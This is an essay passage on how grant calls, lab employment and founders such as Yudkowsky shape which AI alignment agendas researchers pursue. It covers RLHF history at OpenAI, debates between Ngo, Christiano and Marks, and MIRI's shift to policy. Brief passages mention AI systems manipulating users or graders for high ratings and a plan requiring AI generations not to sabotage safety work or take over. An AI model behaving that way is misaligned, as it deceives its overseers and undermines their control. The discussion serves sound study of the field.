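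AISI organised its list by academic discipline and suggested that readers go straight to their own. A complexity theorist could find her field by name and then learn why it might matter for alignment. Open Philanthropy grouped its areas mostly by what could go wrong with language models and how to study it, so readers needed to know something about alignment to find the areas relevant to them. A list like AISI's can change the balance of agendas by bringing in outside specialists, without persuading anyone already in the field to switch.

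UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The budget had grown to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris won a grant to apply the theory of incentives and information to AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford won one to make the outcome of training more predictable. Neither project would have fitted neatly under a starred heading in Open Philanthropy's call, although Open Philanthropy accepted some applications outside its list.

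The two funders are linked through Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began (Transformer, *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). Coefficient Giving has since approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation that he leads. Anthropic and OpenAI also back the Alignment Project, with OpenAI contributing £5.6 million. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* refers applicants to the research lists of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood for more ideas.

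AISI explained that some sections of its list were more detailed than others largely because its staff and collaborators had worked on those areas, and it asked readers not to treat the detail as a sign of importance. Both funders tried to prevent an easy misreading of their lists.

### Calls in 2026

In February 2026 the UK government announced a second round of the Alignment Project, which UK AISI expected to open that summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2026). AISI now says in *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grants. A researcher who spent the spring shaping a proposal around the earlier list would have to find another funder or change the project.

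Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, invited proposals until 17 May 2026 for research on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from the most capable AI systems. Its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in the other, for projects lasting one to three years. Lightcone Commons, a new fund with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others, plans four funding rounds a year and closed its first in August.

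Coefficient Giving has moved towards finding projects itself, though according to the digest it already found most of its grants through its own research. It closed its call for AI governance research and explained that it would put more staff time into identifying critical gaps. Through *Project Tailwind*, it is looking for people who could found ambitious safety initiatives. It recently approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the organisation's first conversation with him.

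This gives personal contact more weight, because anyone can read a public call, but a grantmaker searching for founders has to know that they exist. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which promotes a new funding database, makes a similar point. It says that large funders are well suited to big grants, repeat grantees and opportunities already in their networks, while many small or early projects fall outside their reach. The database is meant to fill that gap, so its makers have an interest in the claim, but the average grant sizes in the table are consistent with it.

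### Writing for the list

A published list can affect which agenda a researcher chooses. If she has three ideas and only one is on a starred topic, she applies with that one because it has the best chance of a grant. She may also treat the star as evidence that experts think well of the topic. That is reasonable up to a point, since Open Philanthropy consulted technical advisers before writing its list.

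Applicants can also respond to what they think a funder wants, either before it publishes a list or in ways it didn't request. Ines might drop a theoretical project during her fellowship because she has heard that theory is hard to fund. Another applicant might keep her research much the same but describe it in the funder's vocabulary. For example, she could present a study of how models form abstractions as a study of "inductive biases", which was on Open Philanthropy's list and had no dagger.

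These responses are hard to measure because people don't submit applications for ideas they have abandoned. They can also mislead the funder. Open Philanthropy described its call as partly an experiment to learn about demand for funding in AI safety research. But if many people applied to study jailbreaks, some did so because the call had starred that topic, and the number of applications would not show how many would have chosen it anyway. Open Philanthropy reduced the pressure a little by asking for only 300 words at first and telling people to have a low bar for applying.

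Newcomers can also help write the next list. Fellows in MATS's Coefficient Giving stream can investigate grants, persuade potential grantees to take up neglected work, and draft sections of future calls under a mentor's guidance. Drafting usually involves a long literature review and conversations with many outside experts. Readers can't tell from the finished list how independently those experts formed their views.

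*The Elasticity of Science* (2020), by the economist Kyle Myers, estimates how much money it takes to get American biomedical scientists to change research topics. Myers studied how they responded when the National Institutes of Health offered funding for particular topics, some closer to their existing work than others. Even a small change of direction required a substantial amount of money. Myers also found that the benefits may outweigh the extra cost, since the targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists.

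His result suggests that a call for proposals mostly attracts people already working on related topics, at least in an established science. Newcomers to alignment are probably easier to redirect. A biomedical scientist may have a laboratory, specialised staff and twenty years of publications on one disease, while Ines has one paper on evaluations and could reuse much of her code for a project on control. The scientist can also apply for ordinary grants on a topic she chooses, whereas a single funder provides most of the philanthropic money in AI safety. However, many people join the field because they hold a particular view of the danger, and some would rather leave than work on something they think is useless. Myers's estimates can't be applied directly to alignment, but his method would work there if funders shared their application records.

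### Renewing short grants on visible output

Open Philanthropy expected a grant for a single project to last between six months and two years. In a footnote to the first published version of *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it acknowledged that fundamental research often takes many years or even decades to produce usable techniques. A researcher doing such work therefore has to ask for more money long before the main result could exist, and the funder has to judge her on something else, such as papers, software or a convincing account of what she has learned.

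AISI reviews progress more often. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out monthly payments in arrears, which depend on reports against milestones. This is a sensible way to protect public money and suits experiments with known stages, but it suits mathematicians less well when they don't yet know what they will be trying to prove in six months.

Frequent reviews can change the balance of a field even if each one has only a modest bias. Suppose that 100 people start work on a problem that yields quick results and another 100 on a problem that doesn't. All have six-month grants, and at each review funders renew 90 per cent of the grants in the first group but only 60 per cent in the second. After two years and four reviews, about 66 people remain on the first problem and 13 on the second. With two-year grants and a single review at the same renewal rates, the numbers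 would be 90 and 60. The same pattern would appear if the second problem was in fact unproductive and funders were right to renew fewer of its grants, so the headcounts alone can't show whether the reviews did any harm.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose own work is mostly theoretical, proposed a related model of selection in December 2024. He thinks the field has filled up with people working on whatever is easy to make progress on, and has lost many of those who attempted the hard parts. He gave the example of two invented researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, gets some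 small but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on.

Neither of them has to be lazy or dishonest for this to happen. Alice may even have learned more than Bob, but she leaves the field and he stays. In Wentworth's example, she leaves because of how she judges her own work, before any funder turns her down. Short grants would add to the effect, because at renewal Bob would have something to show, while Alice could only explain why she failed. Someone replying to Wentworth said that if good work can look unimpressive for years, funders will find it hard to know whom to fund and to defend the decision to anyone else.

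Other replies disputed the example itself. One critic thought Wentworth was far too confident that Alice was right to give up and that Bob was getting nowhere. The critic argued that the known objections to both agendas describe worst cases and do not rule out a patchwork of partial solutions. In the critic's view, people often abandon an approach at the first serious obstacle, when they should find out whether the obstacle is real by choosing a version of the problem they can make progress on.

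Another critic compared the dispute with the history of language models, in which sceptics spent years dismissing neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers that had made no progress on real understanding. Many academics also disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that proved to be an important step. Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but complained that in alignment the work that spreads best is poor too. He suggested asking whether a result would still be useful once the rest of the problem had been solved. He judged interpretability less harshly by that standard, and thought it might plausibly be on course to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expects.

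Wentworth also faced the objection that he had misdescribed MATS scholars, as the programme then called its fellows. He wanted the field to recruit people with about as much applied mathematics as a physics postdoc, because he believes they are better at finding a way into hard problems. If MATS fellows already have more of the necessary ability than he supposed, their choice of tractable projects needs another explanation, such as their mentors' topics or the need for a publication. Rocket and colleagues' observations of the winter 2023-24 cohort give some support to the publication explanation. In that case, Wentworth's selection effect would remain but the remedy would change, because recruiting stronger mathematicians would do little if they faced the same deadlines.

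Jan Kulveit gives an example from his own group, Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS) in Prague, so he is an interested party. He recalls that at a retreat in early 2023 the group discussed several ways to get more out of language models, including letting them write down intermediate steps and building software around them so they could act as agents. The group saw these as easy ways to advance AI capabilities. It published nothing about them and kept working on a theory of agents made of other agents. Kulveit believes that if ACS had pursued the language model ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and getting funding. He concludes that researchers get almost no credit for harmful work they decide not to do.

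Kulveit later explained that he was mainly describing 2023 to 2025, and that since 2026 ACS has had more funding and has been growing reasonably fast. Another participant in the discussion looked up past grants and estimated that the group had received around $2 million, mostly through SFF and more recently from Coefficient Giving. So funders did support this kind of theory, though perhaps less than Kulveit would have liked. His account can't establish that the choice of topic caused the difficulty, because small groups can struggle for money for many other reasons and nobody can observe how ACS would have done with a different topic. The recovery may not mean that any funder changed its mind about the theory, since it came in the year when Coefficient Giving expected to more than double its spending on AI safety.

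## Jobs: human feedback research at OpenAI and after

AI companies can offer a steady salary without a grant application every six months, many colleagues and the most capable models, which a small group like ACS often can't. In return, the companies have a say in what their researchers work on. The best-documented case is RLHF. Between 2017 and 2022, OpenAI researchers who worried about the risks of advanced AI turned RLHF from a way of training simulated robots into one of the methods behind ChatGPT. People who worked there still disagree about whether this made AI safer.

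### From simulated robots to chatbots

Paul Christiano joined OpenAI after finishing a doctorate in 2017 and eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to Filan's (2021) interview with him. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalled that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if someone did. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI, convinced him that using real people would be more compelling.

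Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried the method on Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one closer to what they wanted. A neural network learned from these choices to predict a reward for each moment of behaviour. If the predicted rewards add up to R(A) over clip A and R(B) over clip B, the method assumes that

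probability of preferring A = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The predicted chance that a person prefers clip A is 50 per cent if both clips have the same total predicted reward, and about 73 per cent if clip A's total is higher by 1. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to fit the choices people made, while the agent learns by trial and error to earn as much predicted reward as it can. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write as a formula.

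Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave two reasons for studying human feedback. It could let people teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down, which would help address the concern that systems will pursue the wrong objectives. It could also let developers use reinforcement learning on many more tasks, which would appeal to any company that sells AI.

RLHF breaks down on tasks whose results people can't judge, and in 2018 OpenAI researchers published two proposals for handling them. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed one of these, iterated amplification. Suppose a person has to name the largest risks in a hundred-page engineering design. She splits the question into smaller ones, gives each to a copy of an AI model, and combines the answers. The developers then train the model to produce the combined answer by itself.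 In the next round, she works with copies of the improved model and can answer harder questions.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei justified the work on safety grounds. When people can't judge how well a system meets the real goal, they tend to train it on a convenient substitute, such as users' reported satisfaction, and the system may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. The experiments covered only five puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written program stood in for the person. The model learned the puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. The researchers pointed out that this didn't show whether people can split up real problems.

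The other proposal was debate. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei argued mathematically that perfect debaters could help a limited judge settle questions far too hard for the judge alone. They presented debate as a way to align systems stronger than people, but their only experiment used images of handwritten digits. Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, proposed a third method, recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems trained on human feedback help people judge the next system.

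The first RLHF paper came out before either of OpenAI's two ambitious proposals, so OpenAI's researchers did not start with those ideas and retreat to RLHF. Christiano says he always meant RLHF as the base. He planned to have it working on language models by mid-2018 and to build a first version of amplification by the end of that year, and he says both estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

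In September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues published the language model version of this work, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They argued that human values are often easiest to express in language, so learning rewards for language was key to making reinforcement learning practical and safe. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of a model's writing. For summaries they used 60,000, and the model learned to copy whole sentences from the article. Judges rated these summaries highly, perhaps because they relied on simple rules of thumb. Their approval didn't show that the summaries were good, which was a small case of the problem that amplification and debate were meant to solve.

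Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over his team. The team improved the method until it looked ready for products. Some members, eventually led by Ryan Lowe, developed InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Others studied simple tasks in which people needed AI help with parts of the work, which was closer to amplification. Christiano returned to theoretical research at the start of 2021, and Leike, who had moved to OpenAI, took over the team. Christiano thinks putting ideas into practice teaches researchers how to implement later alignment methods, even very different ones.

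Meanwhile John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, was working on WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, remembers Schulman presenting it as an alignment project, arguing that a model that can look things up might be more honest. Several safety-minded researchers joined because of this argument. A former member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as WebGPT without the web.

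### Ngo's argument about company incentives

Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and later at OpenAI. He says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. Ngo (2026) argues in *What just happened?* that safety-minded researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic helped the companies build more capable AI, and that "alignment research" gradually came to include almost anything they did. He thinks someone with unusual foresight who cared only about capabilities would have produced much the same RLHF papers.

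Ngo thinks that some arguments of the time could justify almost any project. One example is the argument about "overhang", a stock of easy improvements that nobody has made yet. If the stock grows, someone may later use it all at once and AI may advance suddenly, so it could be safer to make the improvements now. Ngo objects that people used this reasoning to defend faster algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness of AI, each time assuming that something else would limit progress. That assumption fails if safety researchers speed up every input.

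Employment made these arguments harder to challenge. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his years there, and thinks that Christiano's good record on other questions made OpenAI's strategy look better than it was. According to Ngo, Christiano privately opposed the push for larger language models, while Amodei defended it partly because he thought safety research needed them. Outsiders couldn't see this disagreement, so a newcomer could have wrongly taken Christiano's presence at OpenAI as an endorsement of the push.

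Some of the best evidence for employers' influence comes from DeepMind. In 2018 and 2019 many of its leaders believed that AI would have to learn by acting in a world, so the company concentrated on virtual environments. Ngo, Leike and a colleague on the safety team therefore used human feedback to teach simulated characters to follow instructions. After Irving arrived from OpenAI, he started DeepMind's first large language model with Jack Rae and then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Leike moved from virtual characters to language models when he changed companies. Researchers with the same worry about AI worked on different projects depending on what their employer was building. But language models also improved greatly in those years, and a researcher free to choose any project might have switched to them too.

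Irving continued to develop debate at Google DeepMind, so Ngo's claim that the next step after RLHF more or less never came is too strong in debate's case. There, he co-wrote *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), which addressed a weakness of the original rules, under which the honest debater might have needed an exponential number of computing steps to make its case. The new rules reduced this to a polynomial number, even against a dishonest opponent with far more computing power. Irving also co-wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), and the Australian government helped fund *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

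Ngo is more convincing about what companies put into their products. He says Anthropic replaced much of the human feedback with feedback from AI, and he knows of only two attempts at more principled oversight research at OpenAI, neither of which got far. He acknowledges in a footnote that debate is the one approach with substantial theoretical results. The careers of debate's inventors suggest that working for OpenAI changed their projects more than their beliefs. Christiano left to work on theory, and Irving eventually went to UK AISI, still working on debate.

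### Christiano's defence

Christiano wrote his defence of RLHF research in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. He argued that researchers learn more by building the basic method and seeing how it fails than by speculating about its failures. Debate and recursive reward modelling also use the same techniques, because both require a model to learn from a judge it can consult only sparingly. He didn't claim that all RLHF research was alignment research, and said that each project needed its own argument that it addressed an important failure.

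As for the downsides, he thought RLHF mattered little to OpenAI's commercial success at the time, since training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. His "wild guess" was that his own work on RLHF and language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI by a few tenths of a per cent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. In a comment under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he added that others would have developed RLHF anyway. He credited Schulman's team with building ChatGPT and believed they would have built it, or something equally good, without the earlier work.

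Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this hard to believe. He guessed that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought two earlier OpenAI models, one trained on examples and the other with RLHF, differed only modestly.

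Ngo sides with Habryka. He cites OpenAI's finding that its labellers preferred a small InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times larger. This is evidence against Christiano's view only if OpenAI had already trained that GPT-3 on good examples, as Ngo interprets the result. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, also suggested to him that InstructGPT was probably fitted too closely to the labellers' tastes. The size of the effect is uncertain, and even a large one wouldn't show that OpenAI's researchers chose RLHF for commercial reasons.

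### The reply from Anthropic

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied to Ngo at length. He acknowledges that he has a stake in the question because he follows much the same policy as Christiano and Leike, and should change it if theirs made things worse.

He replied, in part, that if researchers had tried debate before RLHF and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have told whether the arguments had helped or only the human judgements had. Marks also thinks that useful applications are a good test of whether an insight is real, and that researchers who avoid any question related to capabilities will do worse science. Ngo answered that asking only whether a method works yields very little information. He would rather see researchers investigate surprising behaviour out of curiosity, as Darwin did with birds and beetles.

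Marks also thinks that Ngo counted the downsides of alignment work but not its benefits. He points out that current models mostly don't cause havoc, produce reasoning that people can roughly follow, and can help with tasks whose results are hard to check. Many of the faults that make an AI model a bad product are alignment faults, so progress on alignment will almost inevitably help sales. Marks agrees with Ngo that the overhang arguments look poor in retrospect. Ngo accepts that many things have gone better than expected but puts most of this down to luck, and he doubts that anyone can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise.

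Another participant argued that companies have their own reasons to fix problems that customers and executives can see. If safety researchers fix these problems early, they may have less time for ones that nobody will pay to solve. A critic replied that this assumes development will pause once a problem becomes obvious. A company may notice a fault and start work on it long before anyone is willing to halt development.

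If the first participant is right, scalable oversight is a mixed case. Companies want better ways to grade difficult work because they can use the grades for training. Ngo expects most of this research to produce useful training data for current models without making it possible to supervise much more capable ones. A team at Anthropic can therefore have the same name as the 2018 agenda and face strong pressure to work on the half of it that is profitable sooner.

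### Do leaders choose the convenient theory?

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth illustrates his theory about company leaders with an imagined chief executive called Sam, who wants to win the race to advanced AI but needs a safety strategy. Sam consults Eliezer, whose theory implies that nobody should race, and Paul, whose theory might allow it if read generously. Sam adopts Paul's theory, and the version that spreads through the company is even more favourable to racing than the original. The result is the same whether Sam is cynical or sincerely worried and good at rationalising.

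The names make it fairly clear whom Wentworth means, though he offers the story as a model and cites no documents. The last step of the story fits the history best. Christiano didn't support scaling up GPT-2, yet people outside OpenAI came to associate him with aggressive scaling. Ngo also remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress would reduce the danger of a computing overhang. When Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the supply of computing power, he concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman may instead have changed his mind, but either way the argument allowed OpenAI to build faster.

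The history fits the first step less well. Amodei helped to develop the ideas that OpenAI used, so he wasn't simply an executive choosing between two outside advisers. Christiano's theory also had evidence in its favour, and even Ngo thinks events have borne out Christiano's prediction that AI would improve more gradually than Yudkowsky expected. A leader who cared only about accuracy might have picked the same adviser. Leaders don't always choose the fastest course either, since Anthropic held Claude back instead of releasing it before ChatGPT. A better test would be whether the company's theory changed when new evidence favoured slowing down.

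Leaders' preferences could also affect the field through hiring. If companies hire people whose theories are compatible with building AI, those people get the salaries, the junior colleagues and access to the models.

### What a job offers and requires

Access to models is one reason researchers join companies. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced systems. Some company employees said they had little more access than academics, so joining a company may provide less access than researchers expect. Agent foundations research hardly requires access to models, but researchers who want to change how a company trains its next model can do little from outside.

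Pay also draws researchers to lab jobs. Transformer puts the average computer science doctoral stipend at roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Some people refuse the money. Wentworth commented on Ngo's post that he could probably earn ten times as much in a capabilities job, but would rather not die. But someone like Ines, whose fellowship is ending, may have rent to pay and no comparable offer from a theory group.

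Employers also select for skills. MATS says its empirical track produces work partly for the safety teams of frontier labs, so its entry requirements give some idea of what is useful there. Fellows must be able to design experiments on language models, run them at moderate scale in Python and judge which are worth running. Degrees and seniority count for less than in other tracks. An applicant who had spent two years writing proofs would have had few chances to show these skills. When Ngo arrived at DeepMind, its safety team had less choice and mainly hired people without traditional machine learning backgrounds, because few specialists took human-level AI seriously.

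Fellowships then connect the training to the jobs. MATS reports that people in its Anthropic stream often go on to Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI, and Anthropic also runs its own fellowship. Both sides learn more from several months of joint work than they could from an interview. Fellows who can choose their project also have a reason to prefer one that a prospective employer would want them to continue.

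### Publication review

Jacob Hilton, who worked on WebGPT and was at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure and that there was still room for research that wasn't aimed at a product. He suspected that this had become harder. Another former employee, who asked not to be named, described OpenAI's publication review as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, whose comments were mostly about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. He said that people avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish, and that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

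If he is right, the review favours some agendas over others. An evaluation that shows a company's own model behaving dangerously is harder to publish than a method that makes the model more reliable, so a young researcher who needs papers for her next job may choose to work on the method before anything is reviewed.

He is one anonymous source, but there are similar accounts from other companies. Someone who says they joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 wrote under Ngo's post that researchers were told that, if asked about extinction risk, they should call such talk alarmist and change the subject to health or climate. According to the commenter, it took months of internal argument before the safety team could publish more, and the situation then steadily improved. The commenter says the resistance came mostly from middle managers who didn't understand the technical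 issues, not from the top of the company.

Marks says he also publishes less than he used to. Some of his work is too routine to write up, some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models, and some makes the models more valuable, so publishing it would mean arguing with colleagues who worry about helping competitors. The last two reasons would apply to many projects to align a company's own products. The research most useful to the employer may therefore be the hardest for newcomers elsewhere to learn from. Nobody has counted the projects that researchers at any of the three companies dropped because of review.

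### Company influence in 2026

Companies also influence people they don't employ, for instance through the lists of research directions that Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish. A student who picks a topic from one of these lists knows somebody at the company is interested in the answer, but she may not know which topics the company's staff left out as commercially awkward or already under way in private.

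Inside the companies, automating alignment research is now the agenda that most resembles RLHF in its early years. Ngo believes that Anthropic has pushed hard for it over the past year, and that Leike, a long-standing advocate who now works there, probably played a large part. Under the plan Marks describes, each generation of AI must fail to take over, must not sabotage the safety work, and must be capable enough to help make the next generation safe. Ngo objects that a model that is good at alignment research will also be good at capabilities research, and that people can't tell how close a model is to taking over until it does. As with RLHF, companies have commercial reasons to build such models whether or not the safety argument is right.

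An employer can also change what people work on without persuading anyone. In an August 2026 post, Anthropic said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The company's own figure is nearly four times the 40 technical safety staff McAleese counted there a year earlier. Little of this work would count as alignment research under the definition used here, so the transfer probably had little effect on the balance between agendas.

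## Founders: Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

When Eliezer Yudkowsky started writing about the dangers of advanced AI, there was no field for people to join, so he had to persuade them first, whereas a company can move its staff to new work without persuading them. Transformer reports that many of today's most prominent alignment researchers credit his writing with shaping their decision to enter the field. They mention his essays on existential risk and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction whose hero investigates magic as a scientist would. This is a journalist's summary of what successful researchers say about themselves. It leaves out people who read the same work and chose other careers, so it can't show how often his writing changed a reader's career.

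Readers could also come to share the worry without choosing a research agenda. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, a physics doctoral student asked how to help. The student had followed LessWrong for years and had come to think that AI would kill everyone, but had no research topic in mind and planned only to apply to MATS.

### From Friendly AI to agent foundations

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, recounts its history in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky looked into the question and decided he had been completely wrong. By about 2003 the institute was working on what he called the Friendly AI problem, now known as alignment.

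From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, put most of its effort into building communities, including the one around LessWrong. It changed its name and made agent foundations its main work only in 2013. By then it already had readers who saw the alignment problem largely as Yudkowsky did, and many of the people who might have proposed a rival agenda had learned about alignment from his essays.

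Nate Soares, who set up the agent foundations team with Yudkowsky, explained the research in 2015 by asking what we would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. Ngo recalls the question in *What just happened?*. For instance, if developers had unlimited computing power and still couldn't write a program that reliably pursued a simple goal, they would be missing an idea that faster computers wouldn't supply.

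In the tiling problem, for example, an AI system that rewrites itself can't predict everything the new version will do, because that version may be more intelligent. It has to trust the new version on general principles, such as an understanding of its goals. Abram Demski, who worked on the problem at MIRI, describes his research in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). He looks for conditions that would justify this trust, so that a system would keep its safety-relevant properties even if it changed everything else about itself. He also wants to know when people can justifiably trust an AI system.

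Outsiders find it hard to check progress on problems like this. In Yudkowsky's 2018 dialogue, the character who speaks for him repeatedly warns against drawing direct links from MIRI's research to its applications. The warning may be sound, since mathematicians often can't say in advance what a concept will be good for. But without those links, newcomers had to take a lot on trust, including the founders' sense of which confusions were worth clearing up.

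In 2017 MIRI's leaders moved their main effort to a new programme that involved more engineering. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI continued to support both this programme and the earlier one on a smaller scale.

### The parts of charisma

Charisma, as an explanation for why people followed Yudkowsky, covers at least five things that someone could check separately: he stated the problem early, he writes vividly, he seems to have unusual insight, his institute controlled jobs, and some people may be loyal to him personally.

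Being early is the easiest to check, because the essays have dates, and it is a reasonable ground for some deference. Suppose a newcomer thinks that one in five unconventional thinkers has excellent judgement about new technology, and that half of those people would have spotted the alignment problem by 2003, against one in twenty of the rest. On these invented figures, learning that Yudkowsky spotted it by then should raise her confidence in his judgement from 20 to about 71 per cent. He also held to his view while it was unpopular. Until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject, and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics felt the suspicion people have of someone recruiting for a religion. A newcomer who had followed the academic consensus in 2013 would have concluded there was nothing to work on.

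The calculation provides much less evidence about agent foundations, because recognizing that a machine could be intelligent without being kind takes a different skill from knowing which mathematics would make it kind. Yudkowsky's first plan, in 2000, was to build an intelligent machine as fast as he could.

A vivid style is almost no evidence of an agenda's merit. It can help readers judge merit indirectly, because they are more likely to finish a long argument if they enjoy it, and then they can check it. But someone can finish Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story full of admiration for his way of thinking without having read any claim about tiling agents. A researcher could measure the effect of style by giving one group an argument for an agenda in Yudkowsky's prose, giving another group the same argument in the style of a journal article, and asking both how promising the agenda looks.

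Yudkowsky's central worry has gained a lot of support. In 2023 the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. His predictions about how AI would develop have held up less well than those of Christiano, who expected more gradual progress. Bourgon also acknowledges that some people at MIRI underestimated how impressive GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would be and how seriously the public would take the danger. A newcomer who checked this record would probably trust MIRI on whether advanced AI is dangerous but be more careful about its forecasts, which matter a great deal in choosing between agendas.

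She could also look at results. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. This was a personal opinion, but the employee was also defending the institute's record to possible donors. Evidence that researchers unconnected to MIRI use the team's results would be more persuasive.

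According to McAleese's figures, MIRI had more than half of the positions in agent foundations before it closed its technical research. Researchers who loved this mathematics had few other places to do it, whatever they thought of Yudkowsky. A job offer is some evidence that the work is worthwhile, since someone has chosen to fund it. But an offer from MIRI was not fully independent support for the ideas in Yudkowsky's essays, because he was one of the people who decided what MIRI funded.

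A researcher's personal loyalty to a leader gives her no information about his agenda. This loyalty is hard to observe while the leader and his followers agree, but it shows when he changes his mind. Bourgon says that MIRI tries to avoid this sort of attachment, and that people there should drop an old MIRI belief or strategy if it turns out to be wrong.

### The turn to policy

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main work. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI research for a very long time. Yudkowsky's writing contributed to this hope. His article calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that an extinction-level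 catastrophe was extremely likely without an international government effort to suspend frontier research.

The verdict on research depended largely on how soon human-level AI would arrive. In an autumn 2023 poll, the median MIRI researcher expected it in nine years, though one expected it to take 52. Someone who expects a much longer wait, or who thinks governments will impose a pause, can agree with Yudkowsky about the danger and still find agent foundations worth pursuing. Bourgon's update includes a dissenting view from within MIRI that research was the organization's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that MIRI could use its agent foundations experience to develop theoretical frameworks for regulators.

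MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had "sponsored" the team, no longer expected this type of work to produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided to part ways. In the discussion of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), Rob Bensinger of MIRI's communications staff said the leaders lacked "enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, although he thought it was good that the research existed.

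One reader found this odd, because a pause is useful only if people use the extra time, so an organisation that campaigns for one might be expected to pay for the research it would make possible. Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more. Later in 2024, a member of MIRI's communications team described this research as "much less than before" in a reply to a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum.

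### Who kept the agenda

Demski expected to continue working on tiling agents after leaving MIRI. When he wrote about his departure, he had been out of work for a little over a month and had no funding yet, though he had opened a Patreon account so that readers could pay him directly. Much of his research time in the first half of the year had gone into the decision that ended his job, and later into applying for grants and looking for work. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him that continuing with tiling agents seemed better than switching to something else, so even some of his colleagues did not see the leaders' loss of hope as a reason for him to stop.

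He wanted to change how he worked. At MIRI he had done highly secretive research, and the idea was always that something would happen if the researchers produced a good enough result, though he never knew quite what. He thinks secrecy slowed the work because it cut off feedback. It probably also made researchers more dependent on the founders' judgement, since few other people could see their work.

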